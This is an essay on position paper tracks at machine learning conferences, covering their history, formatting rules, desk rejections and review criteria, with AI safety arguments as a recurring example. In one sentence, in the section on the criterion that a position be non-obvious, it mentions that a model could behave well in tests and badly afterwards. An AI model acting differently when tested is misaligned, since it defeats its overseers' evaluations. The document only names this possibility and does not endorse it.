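# Position paper tracks at machine learning conferences and their use for AI safety arguments

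## How machine learning conferences publish, and how position tracks began

A position paper argues for a view about what should be done and supports it with reasons and evidence. Since 2024 some large machine learning conferences have reviewed such papers in a position track, a part of the conference with its own chairs and criteria. The main track, where most papers go, is for new methods, experiments and theorems. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) opened its position track in 2024, and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) followed in 2025. Both publish accepted position papers in their proceedings, the permanent, citable record of the conference.

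Position tracks matter particularly to people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of their reasoning is about systems that nobody has built yet, or about what companies and governments should do before anyone builds them. It often lacks an experiment or a proof, and main track reviewers usually want one or the other. The field's unusual way of publishing explains why a place in the proceedings is worth having.

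### Why conferences count for more than journals

Machine learning researchers publish their finished work as conference papers, whereas researchers in most sciences give talks at conferences and publish in journals. Conference organisers have complete manuscripts peer reviewed, reject most of them and publish the rest. Many authors never submit the work to a journal.

Most of the venues that machine learning researchers treat as important are conferences, though there are good journals too. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading meeting, wants reviewers who have published at respectable venues, and its 2027 author guidelines list the ones that qualify. The list includes nineteen conferences and six journals. National ranking schemes also grade conferences, and the listing site *Conference Information* shows that three of them give their top grade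 to AAAI, a general artificial intelligence conference. Universities advertise conference papers much as they would advertise journal articles in other fields. In *USC at the International Conferences on Machine Learning (ICML)* (2024), USC Viterbi, the University of Southern California's engineering school, announced twenty papers at that year's ICML, which it called one of the most prestigious conferences in the field.

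The usual explanation for why machine learning publishes through conferences is speed. Journal review can take a year or more and has no fixed end, whereas a conference must choose its papers before it meets. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025* set deadlines of 15 May for main track submissions and 23 October for final versions, with decisions due on 18 September. This speed is a large advantage in a field where a result can be outdated within a year. Publishing through conferences has also made them larger than anyone planned. Brunelle's *NeurIPS 2025 Retrospective* quotes the organisers' figure of 21,575 valid main track submissions, for a conference that a couple of hundred people attended in the 1990s.

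### One paper's way through the ordinary process

Suppose a group submitted a paper on a new training method, with experiments showing that it works, to the main track of ICML 2026. ICML's rules required them to register the title, abstract and full list of authors by 23 January on OpenReview, the website where the conference runs its reviewing. The paper was due on 28 January. Its main text could fill up to eight pages, with unlimited extra pages for references and appendices. At least one author, if qualified, also had to agree to review other submissions.

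ICML uses double-blind review. Submissions omit the authors' names so that reviewers do not know who wrote a paper, and authors do not learn who reviewed it. Authors may still post the paper publicly during review, provided that they don't advertise it as an ICML submission. Anonymity therefore depends partly on reviewers not searching for the paper, since they could often find out who wrote it.

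Before review, the chairs reject papers that break the rules on length, format or anonymity, which organisers call desk rejection. Each remaining paper goes to several reviewers. For the main track, ICML tells authors that every claim needs the support of "reproducible experiments and/or sound theoretical analysis", and reviewers mostly look for weaknesses in the experiments and analysis, such as a missing comparison or a step in a proof that does not follow.

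The authors then reply to the reviews in an author response, or rebuttal. In their announcement *ICML 2024*, the conference's programme chairs, Kolter, Heller and colleagues, allotted one week for rebuttals and another for discussion. Authors normally use a rebuttal to clear up something they think a reviewer has misunderstood. According to NeurIPS's *What's Next on the Position Paper Track* (2025), the misunderstanding generally concerns the details of an experiment.

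An area chair oversees the reviews of a group of papers. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) described the job as making sure that the reviews are good and arrive on time, and recommending acceptance or rejection based on the reviews and the discussion. Senior area chairs oversee the area chairs, and the programme chairs above them make the final decisions. If ICML accepts a paper, the authors prepare a final version with one extra page, and ICML publishes it in the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*. In 2026 ICML also began to publish the anonymous reviews and the authors' replies alongside each accepted paper, and it let authors publish in the proceedings without attending the conference in Seoul.

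Other conferences follow the same sequence with some differences. At ICLR, anyone can read and comment on the reviews while the authors are still replying, and rejected submissions stay public with the authors' names attached. For its 2027 meeting, AAAI rejects some papers after a first round of two human reviews and one AI-generated review that has no formal part in the decision. Only the remaining papers get more reviews, and only their authors can reply.

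This publication process works tolerably well for papers that contain a result, but less well for papers that only argue that the field should stop doing something.

### What makes a paper a position paper

In its call for 2025, ICML distinguishes position papers, which argue for a viewpoint about "what should be done", from research papers, which report advances already made. It adds that position papers generally look at machine learning as a whole rather than at a single area.

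*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) is a clear example of a position paper, and its title states its position. It argues that peer review sometimes lets through misleading, flawed or perhaps fraudulent studies, that machine learning conferences have no robust way to correct them afterwards, and that conferences should therefore create a track for papers that challenge earlier ones. Evidence can inform parts of this argument, such as how often bad studies get through, but no experiment could settle whether conferences should create the track.

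Surveys organize an existing body of work. The computer security community calls one kind of survey a "systematization of knowledge", or SoK. One example is *SoK: Data Minimization in Machine Learning* (2026), by Robin Staab and colleagues, which is included in the list *SoK Papers in IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Such a paper may end with recommendations, but a reader who rejects them can still use its overview of the work. NeurIPS excludes literature reviews from its position track in its 2026 call.

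A theory paper reports a completed result in the form of a theorem. For example, Sepanta Zeighami and Cyrus Shahabi published a theoretical analysis of learned database operations at ICML 2024, proving guarantees about how well these operations perform when the data change. A reviewer can check the proof without judging what anyone should do about databases.

The opinion essay is the form closest to a position paper. Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on his own website, argues that general methods which exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods with human knowledge built in, and that researchers should act accordingly. It has probably influenced more people than most conference papers. But it has no citations, and Sutton did not have to convince a reviewer that his historical examples were representative. In its 2026 call, ICML discourages nontechnical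 papers that promote "unsupported opinion" and wants positions to be falsifiable and defensible against credible alternatives.

The line between "should be done" and "already accomplished" is not sharp, because nearly every paper on a new method implicitly recommends using it. ICML gives "everyone should use my new and better learning algorithm" as an example of what is not a real position. A position paper can still include technical work, provided that the work serves an argument about what the field should do. One of ICML's 2026 position papers, for example, disputes forecasts of exponential growth in AI capabilities. It fits an S-shaped curve to the data behind a well-known forecast, finds that growth on this curve has already begun to slow, and proves that a more complex model of its own supports the same hypothesis. Its stated aim is to show how fragile existing forecasts are, rather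 than to offer a rigorous one, and it calls for better forecasting methods.

Elsewhere in computing, a "position paper" can be much less substantial. At SAFECOMP, a conference on the safety of computer systems, it is at most two pages long and may simply summarise unfinished work.

### Where arguments went before 2024

Some papers of this kind got into main tracks before position tracks existed. In *Machine Learning that Matters*, published at ICML in 2012, Kiri Wagstaff, who later chaired ICML's position track, argued that much machine learning research had lost touch with problems that matter outside the field. But such papers had to meet criteria written for other kinds of work. Even in the year the position track opened, ICML required main track papers to contain "novel results", theoretical or empirical.

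Workshops, the smaller and more informal meetings held alongside a conference, were easier to enter. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt presented *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, a widely read critique of how the field writes its papers, at an ICML workshop in 2018. But many workshops don't publish proceedings. ICML lets authors submit a paper from such a workshop to the main conference as if it were new, which suggests that the earlier appearance counts for little.

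Conferences on technology and society offered formal publication, but to a different audience. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, was the best-known argument about large language models from those years. It appeared in 2021 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

At least one machine learning conference had a labelled category for position papers before ICML did. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), first held in February 2023, invited position papers alongside research papers and systematization of knowledge (SoK) papers. It asked authors to begin position paper titles with "Position:", as ICML later did. But SaTML was small and specialised, and position papers were a category within its single programme.

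### The ICML track of 2024

ICML's programme chairs for 2024 were Zico Kolter, Katherine Heller, Adrian Weller and Nuria Oliver. In the autumn of 2023 Kolter and colleagues explained that they were adding a new track because, as the field had grown, many of its most important discussions were taking place outside traditional technical papers. They wanted a separate track for papers that advocate a viewpoint, with the normal reviewing process and clear criteria. According to the main call, papers in the new track would have roughly the same odds of acceptance as those in the main track.

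Wagstaff, who chaired the track, sent the invitation to a mailing list of machine learning researchers on 20 December 2023. In *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, Wagstaff (2023) wrote that the goal was to highlight papers that would stimulate "(productive, civil) discussion" on timely topics. Reviewers would judge submissions mainly on whether they presented a compelling perspective that deserved more exposure among machine learning researchers. The deadline was 1 February 2024, so anyone who learned of the track from this message had six weeks to submit. The review criteria reached the list on 10 January, three weeks before the deadline, and did not require reviewers to agree with a paper's position. Acceptance therefore means that reviewers thought the community should hear an argument, and it is weaker evidence for that argument than acceptance of a theorem is for the theorem.

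Wagstaff's list of possible topics in the first call ranged from copyright to misinformation and included the concerns of "the AI ethics community or the AI/AGI safety community" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's). That entry is missing from the lists in ICML's calls for 2025 and 2026, where the closest topics are regulation and the ethics of research and deployment. The lists are explicitly incomplete, so the omission doesn't exclude safety papers, but researchers now have to infer that such papers are welcome.

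The conference met in Vienna from 21 to 27 July 2024. AIhub's *behind the scenes at icml2024* (2024) records that the third day of the organisers' interview series consisted of two interviews, one with Kolter and the researcher Nicholas Carlini about AI safety and security, and one with Wagstaff about position papers.

ICML repeated the track the next year. *ICML 2025 Call for Position Papers (due Jan. 30, 2025)* (Wagstaff, 2024) contrasts what should be done with what researchers have already accomplished, which the December 2023 message did not do. This contrast has been the standard definition since.

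### How the idea spread

Two more conferences added position paper tracks in 2025. The International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN) set a deadline of 15 February, with Ali Minai of the University of Cincinnati as chair. IJCNN's *Call for Position Papers* gives evaluation criteria under the same six headings, in the same order, as the list Wagstaff sent out in January 2024. Unlike ICML, the IJCNN organisers promised to move a submission that looked more like a research paper to a suitable research track.

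NeurIPS mattered more because of its size and standing. Engelhardt and Rudin (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, announced the track on 1 April 2025 and named ICML's as the precedent. They justified it mainly by pointing to the spread of AI into high-stakes settings, and wanted the people who had designed the methods to discuss how governments, armies and others might put the community's work to good or destructive use. The 2025 NeurIPS call copies ICML's definition of a position paper almost word for word. Engelhardt and Gorman (2025), in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, credited Wagstaff's team but said they hoped to make the two tracks distinct. NeurIPS (2025) called the first year a pilot and accepted 40 papers, a far smaller share of submissions than the main track accepted. The track returned in 2026 with a rewritten call, and NeurIPS (2026) conceded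 that standards of quality and the boundaries between tracks "are still forming".

Some smaller meetings and meetings in neighbouring fields also invite position papers. ANNPR, a meeting on neural networks and pattern recognition, launched a position track for 2026 in its *Call For Papers*. In databases, ICDE's *Call for Data Engineering Future Technologies* solicits position papers for a special track at the 2026 conference.

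| Conference | Papers due | Place for position papers |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE SaTML 2023 | 1 September 2022 | Labelled category in a single programme |
| ICML 2024 | 1 February 2024 | Separate track; again in 2025 and 2026 |
| IJCNN 2025 | 15 February 2025 | Separate track |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 22 May 2025 | Separate track; again in 2026 |
| ICDE 2026 | For the 2026 meeting | Special track on future technologies |
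| ANNPR 2026 | 4 July 2026 | Separate track, new that year |

IJCNN may already have dropped its position paper track. The first announcement of IEEE WCCI 2026, the congress that included IJCNN that year, mentions no position track, and IJCNN's *call for papers* for 2027 invites tutorials, workshops, competitions and panels but no position papers.

Several of the largest conferences have never followed ICML in adding a position track. ICLR's 2027 call has none, although ICLR runs a separate track for blog posts. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, asks for original research in its technical programme, and the track it added in 2026 is for technically sound papers with solid experiments rather than position papers.

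Some conferences without a position paper track still accept papers that argue a position. In computational linguistics, ACL's *Main Conference* call for 2026 lists arguing a position as one of the things a paper may do, and ACL Rolling Review, the conference's reviewing system, lets authors mark a submission as a position paper. RecSys, the conference on recommender systems, accepts position pieces in its main track under the heading "Past, Present, and Future" (*Call for Papers for ACM RecSys 2026*, 2026). None of AAAI's three technical tracks for 2027 is for position papers, but its main track accepts "critical" contributions, such as a principled argument that the field has chosen a bad goal or rests on a bad assumption. Another track is for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In that track, AAAI (2026) will credit a paper for a new perspective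 or analysis, but will also ask whether the authors have evaluated their approach well enough to prove it useful.

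## What a submission must contain and what is rejected before review

Position papers at ICML and NeurIPS must follow some rules of form that don't apply to main track papers. Most of these rules require authors to state plainly what they are arguing for. The chairs also reject papers they think belong in another track, and in 2025 the NeurIPS chairs rejected about a fifth of submissions before review.

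### The title, the abstract and the bold sentence

ICML wants the title to state the position and to start with "Position:". The organisers give examples from an invented field of research. "Quantum Atelic Learning Methods Should Employ Psychic Insights" and "Stop Research on Psychic Properties of Machine Learning" are acceptable titles. "Psychic Quantum Atelic Learning" is unacceptable because it only names a subject. "A Perspective on Psychic Quantum Atelic Learning" is hardly better, since it promises a view without stating it. Roughly, a title passes if somebody could disagree with it. The second acceptable title calls for a halt to a whole line of research, so the organisers evidently don't expect positions to be mild.

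NeurIPS reused the same mock titles for its first track but left out the prefix, and NeurIPS (2025) told authors to format their titles as they would for the main track. One small consequence is that readers who see a NeurIPS position paper in a reference list have to infer from the title's wording that it is an argument, which the prefix makes clear for ICML papers.

Suppose safety researchers want to argue that AI companies should let outside evaluators test new models before release. "Third-Party Evaluation of Frontier Models" would be an acceptable title for a research paper but not for a position paper, because it doesn't state the position. "AI Companies Should Let Outsiders Test Models Before Release" would be acceptable, though at ICML it would also need the "Position:" prefix.

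The abstract states the position briefly, and both conferences suggest a sentence that begins "This position paper argues that". The introduction repeats the position in bold. In 2026 NeurIPS added that a reader should be able to summarise the central claim in fewer than three sentences.

Neither conference explains the bold type, but it makes clear what a paper is claiming. Reviewers of an experimental paper can usually agree on what the authors claim to have found, because the numbers are in a table. An argument is easier to misread, and its authors can more easily retreat under criticism to a milder claim than they first seemed to make. With the thesis in bold on the first page or two, the researchers in the example could not answer a hostile review by saying they only meant that outside testing has some advantages.

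In 2025 ICML said that the abstract and introduction "must" state the position in this way. In 2026 it changed "must" to "should" and moved both instructions to a list of helpful tips, but kept the rule about titles as a requirement. NeurIPS still used "must" for both the abstract and the introduction in 2026.

### Opposing views and the call to action

The most demanding requirement is the alternative views section, where authors must describe and reply to at least one opposing position that a sensible person might hold. The researchers who want outside testing could discuss the worry that it would expose trade secrets, or the view that evaluators can't yet measure the dangers that matter most. A paragraph refuting the view that safety is worthless would not count.

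The criteria that Wagstaff sent out for ICML's first position paper track did not cover opposing views. In 2025, ICML began requiring a section on them and made it a criterion for reviewers, and it kept both rules in 2026. On 28 January 2025, two days before the paper deadline, the organisers clarified that the section had to be in the main body, not an appendix. Only the main body has a page limit, so the section took up space that authors could have used for their own arguments.

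NeurIPS has never required the section. Its calls in both years say that a paper "can (if appropriate)" include one, and the 2026 call also encourages, but does not require, authors to consider how people who disagree might respond. NeurIPS does not say why its policy differs from ICML's. One possible reason is that it invites methods from any discipline, and a separate section suits some of them badly. Philosophers, for instance, often address objections where they come up in the argument.

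The call to action is the newest part. In 2024 and 2025 ICML mentioned a "call to action" only as one kind of position a paper might take. In 2026 it encouraged every author to include a section with plausible steps towards what the paper recommends, so that readers know "what steps should be taken by whom". The section is optional, but such steps are also one of the eight review criteria, so authors who omit the section still need to include them elsewhere in the paper.

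The required call to action is not much of a burden for a strategic argument, which is about what companies or governments should do. The researchers in the example would have to say who picks the evaluators, how long the evaluators get with a model, and who pays. The requirement fits a conceptual argument less well. If a paper argues that researchers use the word "alignment" for two different things, the obvious call to action is to use the word more carefully, which has little substance. NeurIPS has no equivalent requirement.

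Position papers are also exempt from some main track requirements. In 2024, ICML required main track authors to write an impact statement on the possible consequences of their work for society. It made this optional for position papers in 2025 and dropped it in 2026, on the grounds that the paper itself should explain the impact. It also stopped asking for a lay summary, since a position paper should already be accessible to the public. Position paper authors there don't have to review other submissions in return for having their own reviewed, or rank their own papers if they submit several. NeurIPS doesn't require them to fill in the main track's checklist on matters such as reproducibility.

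The table compares the main rules. The column for ICML 2024 is based on the messages that Wagstaff posted.

| Rule | ICML 2024 | ICML 2025 | ICML 2026 | NeurIPS 2025 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Not mentioned | States the position, starts with "Position:" | Same as 2025 | States the position, no prefix | Same as 2025 |
| Position in the abstract | Not mentioned | Required | Recommended | Required | Required |
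| Position in bold in the introduction | Not mentioned | Required | Recommended | Required | Required |
| Alternative views section | Not mentioned | Required | Required | Optional | Optional, encouraged |
| Call to action section | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Encouraged; its content is a review criterion | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Statement on why the paper suits the track | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required, up to 250 words |
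| Excluded papers | New research without a position | New research without a position | Technical research without a real position | New research without a position | Literature reviews; papers that clearly fit another track |

The 2026 rules are the most recent for both conferences. At the end of November 2026, ICML had set 22 January 2027 as the deadline for full papers but had not yet posted its 2027 call, which it said would come soon.

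### The boundary with other tracks

Both conferences have always excluded papers that report new research without arguing for anything. Papers that argue for something but could also be submitted elsewhere are harder to classify. After the track's first year at NeurIPS, the chairs concluded that authors needed much clearer guidance, with examples. The following April, NeurIPS (2026) published a list of well-known papers and the track each would suit. Its three examples for the position track are all ICML position papers, and each is a borderline case for a different reason.

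Papamarkou and colleagues argue in the first paper that Bayesian deep learning, a family of methods for making neural networks represent their own uncertainty, is needed in the age of large-scale AI. The paper covers so much existing work that it is nearly a literature review, but it qualifies as a position paper because it takes a clear stance on where the field should go.

The second paper is on the border with the track for evaluations and datasets. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues argue that graph learning (machine learning on networks of connected items) will lose relevance because its benchmarks are poor. They also introduce and analyse some benchmark setups, but NeurIPS still counts the paper as a position paper because the setups support a wider criticism of how the field measures progress.

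In the third, Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that ordinary probabilistic modelling is enough for working out cause and effect, without the special frameworks that many researchers think necessary. This is close to a main track paper, but its main contribution is a view about how to frame causal inference rather than a concrete algorithm.

Only the first of these titles says directly what the field needs. The second makes a forecast, and the third claims that something is sufficient for a certain purpose. So NeurIPS evidently doesn't require the headline claim to be a recommendation. This helps conceptual work, where the claim is often that people have misunderstood something and the recommendation follows from it.

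An argument without experiments does not automatically belong in the position track. In 2026 NeurIPS asked main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types, three of which are open to largely theoretical or speculative work. Under the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, reviewers should not penalise a "Theory" paper for having no experiments, and a new mathematical definition or framework can count as a significant contribution. "Negative Results" includes impossibility proofs, such as Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that a risk score cannot in general meet several standards of fairness at once. "Concept & Feasibility" is for highly original ideas too large for one paper to validate, which authors may support partly with conceptual arguments. Ambitious arguments might fit this last type, although both examples NeurIPS gives for it are technical methods tested in experiments.

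Under its 2026 rules, NeurIPS may now reject a position paper simply because it clearly meets the criteria for another track. Someone who had proved that a method of supervising AI systems must fail would be safer submitting to the main track, even if they mostly wanted to persuade companies to stop relying on that method. To write a position paper instead, they would have to make the argument that companies should stop relying on the method the main contribution and use the proof as support.

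In its guidance for the evaluations track, NeurIPS (2026) advises authors who are unsure which track to choose to go by the paper's main contribution and, if that doesn't settle it, by how they would like reviewers to evaluate it. They should then frame the paper to match. Authors cannot switch tracks after submitting, and sending the same paper to more than one track can get it rejected from all of them. Unlike IJCNN, NeurIPS does not promise to move misplaced papers to a better track, so a wrong choice can keep a paper out of that year's conference.

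The statement of up to 250 words is meant to catch such mistakes. Authors enter it in the submission form, separately from the paper, and explain why the work suits the position track and not another. The NeurIPS chairs planned to use these statements to check submissions against the new criteria and to improve the criteria for later years. Authors must also say how they used AI tools. They can indicate which disciplines or methods they used, to help the chairs find suitable reviewers.

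### What NeurIPS rejected in 2025

The 2025 track received 657 submissions, and its chairs desk rejected 140 of them, or 21%. Engelhardt and Gorman, who chaired the track, said that people read every submission, in some cases three of the chairs and assistant chairs, and that they used no AI for the screening. They then rechecked all the rejected papers. According to NeurIPS, withdrawals had reduced the number still under consideration to 496 by the time the reviews were complete.

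The chairs rejected some papers for having the wrong format, some for having titles that did not reflect their argument, and others because they had trouble understanding the argument. Engelhardt and Gorman tied these reasons to the track's purpose of starting discussion, and said they had favoured papers whose positions were clear and easy to grasp.

Anyone can check a paper's format, and checking its title against its argument takes only a little judgement, but whether the argument is understandable depends much more on the reader. A chair may struggle with a paper because it is muddled or because it assumes specialist knowledge the chair lacks, and a second reading by people with similar backgrounds won't always show which. The chairs did not say how many of the 140 papers they rejected on each ground, so it is hard to know how often this mattered.

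Engelhardt and Gorman also rejected what they called "semi-technical papers". These made interesting technical arguments and took a position, but the position was generally that the community should use the authors' own approach for a wide range of problems, and the evidence was a set of benchmark results. They thought such papers were too narrow for the track and raised questions that technical reviewers could better answer. They suggested the main track or a workshop on the relevant methods instead.

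I think the chairs were right about most of these papers.

The central claim of some submissions is that one method works better than others, and main track reviewers know how to test such claims. Position track reviewers need not agree with a paper to accept it, so a method could get into the proceedings more easily than rival methods. The call listed arguments for or against a research direction as suitable positions, but added in brackets that this did not mean "a particular algorithm or solution". ICML had introduced that wording for 2025, after the first year of its own position track.

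The distinction between a direction and a solution is still sometimes hard to apply. Researchers usually recommend a direction because they have worked in it, and their best evidence often comes from their own systems. If a safety group argued for more work on monitoring AI systems and supported this with results from a monitor it had built, its paper could be judged to propose either a direction or a solution, depending on how much of it was about the monitor.

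In 2025, position papers were due a week after main track papers, so authors whose papers were rejected as too technical could no longer submit them to the main track that year.

Many authors also learned very little about why their papers were rejected. Engelhardt and Gorman admitted that rejected authors had probably received only a few notes on OpenReview, apologised for being so terse, and wrote to authors individually to explain. They upheld most of the decisions, but sent a few papers to review after what they described as intense internal debate. They also acknowledged that the criteria were more subjective than machine learning researchers are used to, and said they were considering a public appeals process.

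A few decisions changed, which is mildly reassuring about the chairs' willingness to listen but also shows that two readings had not been enough to settle every case. NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would desk reject 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, under a new rule against AI-written papers.

### The complaint about technical topics

After the 2025 decisions, many people in the community thought the NeurIPS track had been biased against technical topics. When the 2026 chairs announced the track's return, they replied that part of the imbalance came from papers that belonged in the main track. They said many of the papers rejected before review had essentially argued that the authors' method was superior and that others should adopt or investigate it. But they accepted that the reviewer pool might also have leaned towards certain kinds of expertise.

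This reply leaves out a third cause, which the 2025 chairs had described. When they announced their decisions, they wrote that some excellent papers "with high technical merit" had not been the best fit for the track's first year. Some of these papers focused too much on methods and implementation, and others needed specialised knowledge that might have limited how many people could join the discussion. The second reason has nothing to do with authors choosing the wrong track, since a paper could argue well for a clear position on a technical question and still be rejected because too few people at the conference could discuss it. The complaint was justified to that extent, although the chairs had places for only 40 papers and had to leave out good work of every kind.

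For 2026, NeurIPS planned to recruit reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks, which should bring in more people who can follow a technical argument. The chairs also said they would put more emphasis on how well authors argue for a position, and not just on how likely it is to start a discussion. The 2026 call invites topics that interest only a specialised part of the community, and drops the 2025 call's description of position papers as generally taking a view of machine learning as a whole.

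The chairs gave three sample titles to show the range they wanted. "Deployment of agentic AI is hurting society" is for almost anyone, and "Virtual cell models must predict more than gene expression" is for people who apply machine learning to biology. The technical example, "Bayesian learning is crucial for LLMs" (large language models), recommends a research direction rather than one group's algorithm, since Bayesian learning is a broad family of methods that many groups have developed.

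Another new rule could have the opposite effect. NeurIPS can now reject a position paper because it appears to meet the criteria for the main track, which is more likely with a technical paper than with one about society. A technical paper therefore needs a stronger case in its 250 words than the paper on agentic AI, which could hardly have gone anywhere else at the conference.

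## How reviewers judge an argument without experiments

Reviewers have to judge the position papers that pass screening without their usual checks. At ICML, main track reviewers rate the soundness of a paper's proofs and experiments. The position track's closest equivalent is a rating for support, and reviewers have to decide for themselves how much reasoning is enough and which claims need evidence.

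On ICML's 2026 review form for position papers, reviewers first answer yes or no to whether the paper states a position, whether its title does, and whether it has an alternative views section. They then describe the paper's strengths and weaknesses and rate its support, significance, discussion potential, clarity and related work, each from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Finally, they recommend acceptance or rejection on a scale from 1 to 6.

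The 2026 review form has no instructions for combining the five marks into a recommendation. Each step on its six-point scale has a label, such as "Borderline accept", but no description, whereas main track reviewers get a description of each step. Position track reviewers also had descriptions in 2024, when ICML used a ten-point scale. An 8 meant a strong argument about an important issue that people had not yet discussed widely.

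### The eight criteria at ICML

ICML has added two criteria, alternative views and the call to action, to its original six. The previous section's paper on why AI companies should let outsiders test their models can illustrate all eight.

A clear *position* is the easiest to check. Reviewers can find the thesis, compare it with the title and ask whether anybody could deny it. This is harder when a paper reports technical work and adds a recommendation at the end, because reviewers must decide whether the authors are actually arguing for the recommendation. The paper on outside testing would pass this check easily, since the form lists policy proposals among its examples of positions.

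To assess *support*, reviewers can check whether the cited sources back the authors' claims, and look for contradictions and missing steps. If the authors describe three cases in which outside testers found a danger that a company had missed, a reviewer can check all three. But reviewers have to judge for themselves how many such cases would justify a general rule, and whether AI models are enough like medicines for the history of drug testing to be relevant.

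Reviewers don't seem to rate papers higher just for having more data. Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, examined 191 submissions to the two tracks. They had a language model grade each paper from 0 to 5 on how closely its thesis depended on empirical material, with 0 for a purely argumentative paper and 4 for one that carried out a study essential to its thesis. The grades had almost no correlation with the reviewers' ratings (0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation). On a common ten-point scale, papers with no central dataset, experiment or benchmark averaged 6.5, and papers built around a measurement study averaged 6.4.

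This is encouraging for anyone writing a purely conceptual paper, with some caveats. The grades measure how empirical a paper is, not how well it argues. A second language model gave the same grade only half the time, and such noise tends to hide weak correlations. The sample also leaves out rejected papers that their authors withdrew, because OpenReview doesn't show them.

ICML's criteria for *significance* and *discussion potential* applied to a paper's topic in 2024 and 2025, but for 2026 ICML changed "topic" to "position" in both. Under the old wording, a bland paper could do well by choosing an important topic, such as AI regulation. Now authors have to show that their own position matters. Reviewers can check some relevant facts, such as how many companies already allow outside testing. But many safety papers also depend on how a small chance of catastrophe compares with a lesser harm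 that is certain, and reviewers have to judge that for themselves.

There is little to check for discussion potential, which is a forecast of how other people will react.

Reviewers can easily see whether a paper has a section on *alternative views*, but they need to know the debate to tell whether the opponents in it are credible. A reviewer who has never worked on AI policy may not notice that the strongest objection to outside testing is missing. Reviewers also don't give the section its own mark from 1 to 4, so a reviewer who finds the replies weak has to explain this in the comments or lower the mark for support.

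The review form has no field for the *call to action*, so reviewers can easily overlook this criterion. They can check that the paper names some steps and the people who should take them, but they have to judge whether those steps are plausible, for instance whether companies would open their models to testers if no law required it.

The last two criteria are closer to ordinary reviewing. For *communication quality*, a reviewer can point to an undefined term, but can't always tell whether a confusing passage is badly written or merely unfamiliar. A separate mark for clarity also partly offsets the unfair advantage unclear arguments have because their mistakes are harder to find. *Context* covers relevant "literature and events", so a paper can cite a new law or an accident as well as research. Reviewers may disagree about whether it should also address blog posts and company reports, where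 much of the debate about AI safety takes place.

### Marking a paper one disagrees with

Both the 2024 and the 2026 forms tell reviewers not to comment on whether they agree with the paper's position. This is hard to do because a reviewer who disagrees with the position usually also has a complaint about the paper. If an argument's premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, the conclusion is true, so a reviewer who rejects the conclusion must think something is wrong with the argument, even if they can't say what. Position papers rarely offer strict proofs, so a reviewer may also accept the premises but believe that something the paper leaves out outweighs them.

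The instruction makes sense if reviewers ask whether the authors could reasonably have been expected to address an objection. Suppose a reviewer opposes outside testing because she thinks protecting trade secrets matters more than the extra safety. She should lower her mark if the authors never mentioned trade secrets, or claimed without evidence that testers don't leak them, but not if they discussed the issue and gave reasons for weighing it differently. Philosophy teachers do much the same when they give a good grade to an essay whose conclusion they reject.

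Reviewers' opinions probably affect their marks anyway. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), which is about datasets of arguments that people have rated for quality, describes one dataset whose creators recorded each rater's stance on the topic because it was likely to influence the ratings. ICML's rule instead keeps disagreements about the conclusion out of the reviews, but this means the area chair isn't told the reviewer's view, which might explain a harsh mark. A private field for that view, visible only to the area chair, might be better.

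### Non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable

For 2026, ICML added that a position must be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives" to count as a proper scientific contribution. The review form has no question about whether the position is non-obvious or falsifiable.

Whether a position is obvious depends on the reader. Many safety researchers find it obvious that a model could behave well in tests and badly afterwards, while a reviewer who works on optimisation may never have considered it. The alternative views section provides a rough test, because a position with a credible opponent can't be obvious to everyone. A position doesn't have to be true to be "defendable", so ICML could reasonably accept two incompatible positions in the same year.

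Falsifiability is the most difficult criterion to apply. The philosopher Karl Popper called a theory falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. For example, one black swan would refute "All swans are white." But "AI companies should let outsiders test their models" is a claim about what companies ought to do, so it would not become false if they ignored it.

The claim does depend on facts, though. The full argument might be that outside testers find dangers that companies miss, that companies can give them access without leaking the model, that finding these dangers prevents serious harm, and that preventing that harm is worth the cost and the delay.

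The first three premises are factual, so evidence could count against any of them. For example, the first would be in doubt if outsiders had tested fifty models and found nothing that the companies' own staff had missed. The last is a value premise, because data can show how long the delay would be but not how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. Conclusions about what people ought to do don't follow from facts alone, a point philosophers usually trace to David Hume. So a position paper that recommends something needs at least one value premise, even if it is unstated.

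People can still argue rationally about values. A critic can show that a value premise conflicts with the authors' other beliefs, or commits them to a conclusion they reject in a similar case. For example, someone who thinks that safety never justifies delay would also have to object to holding back medicines for testing. Such criticism can change minds, but it isn't falsification in Popper's sense.

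Refuting a factual premise doesn't falsify the position either, since other arguments may still support it. If outside testers found nothing new, for example, companies might still have a reason to let them in, such as earning public trust.

ICML doesn't explain what it means by "falsifiable". Almost no recommendation is falsifiable in Popper's sense. On a weaker reading, the position must rest on factual premises that evidence could overturn, and the authors must be willing to give it up, or at least look for a new argument, if that happens. This is probably the most useful reading for reviewers, because it allows recommendations in general but excludes positions that the authors would hold whatever the facts turned out to be.

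Authors could make the rule easy to apply by writing down what would change their minds, but hardly any do. Yang and colleagues found such a statement in only one of the 191 papers they studied, although the language model that classified the papers produced a possible refutation for every one. These papers predate ICML's request for falsifiable positions. Yang and colleagues propose that the tracks require authors to end the introduction with a sentence on which observation or experiment would undermine the central claim. This would take serious authors almost no effort and would give reviewers something definite to look for. It would be even more useful if authors also had to state their main value premise, which no observation will reveal.

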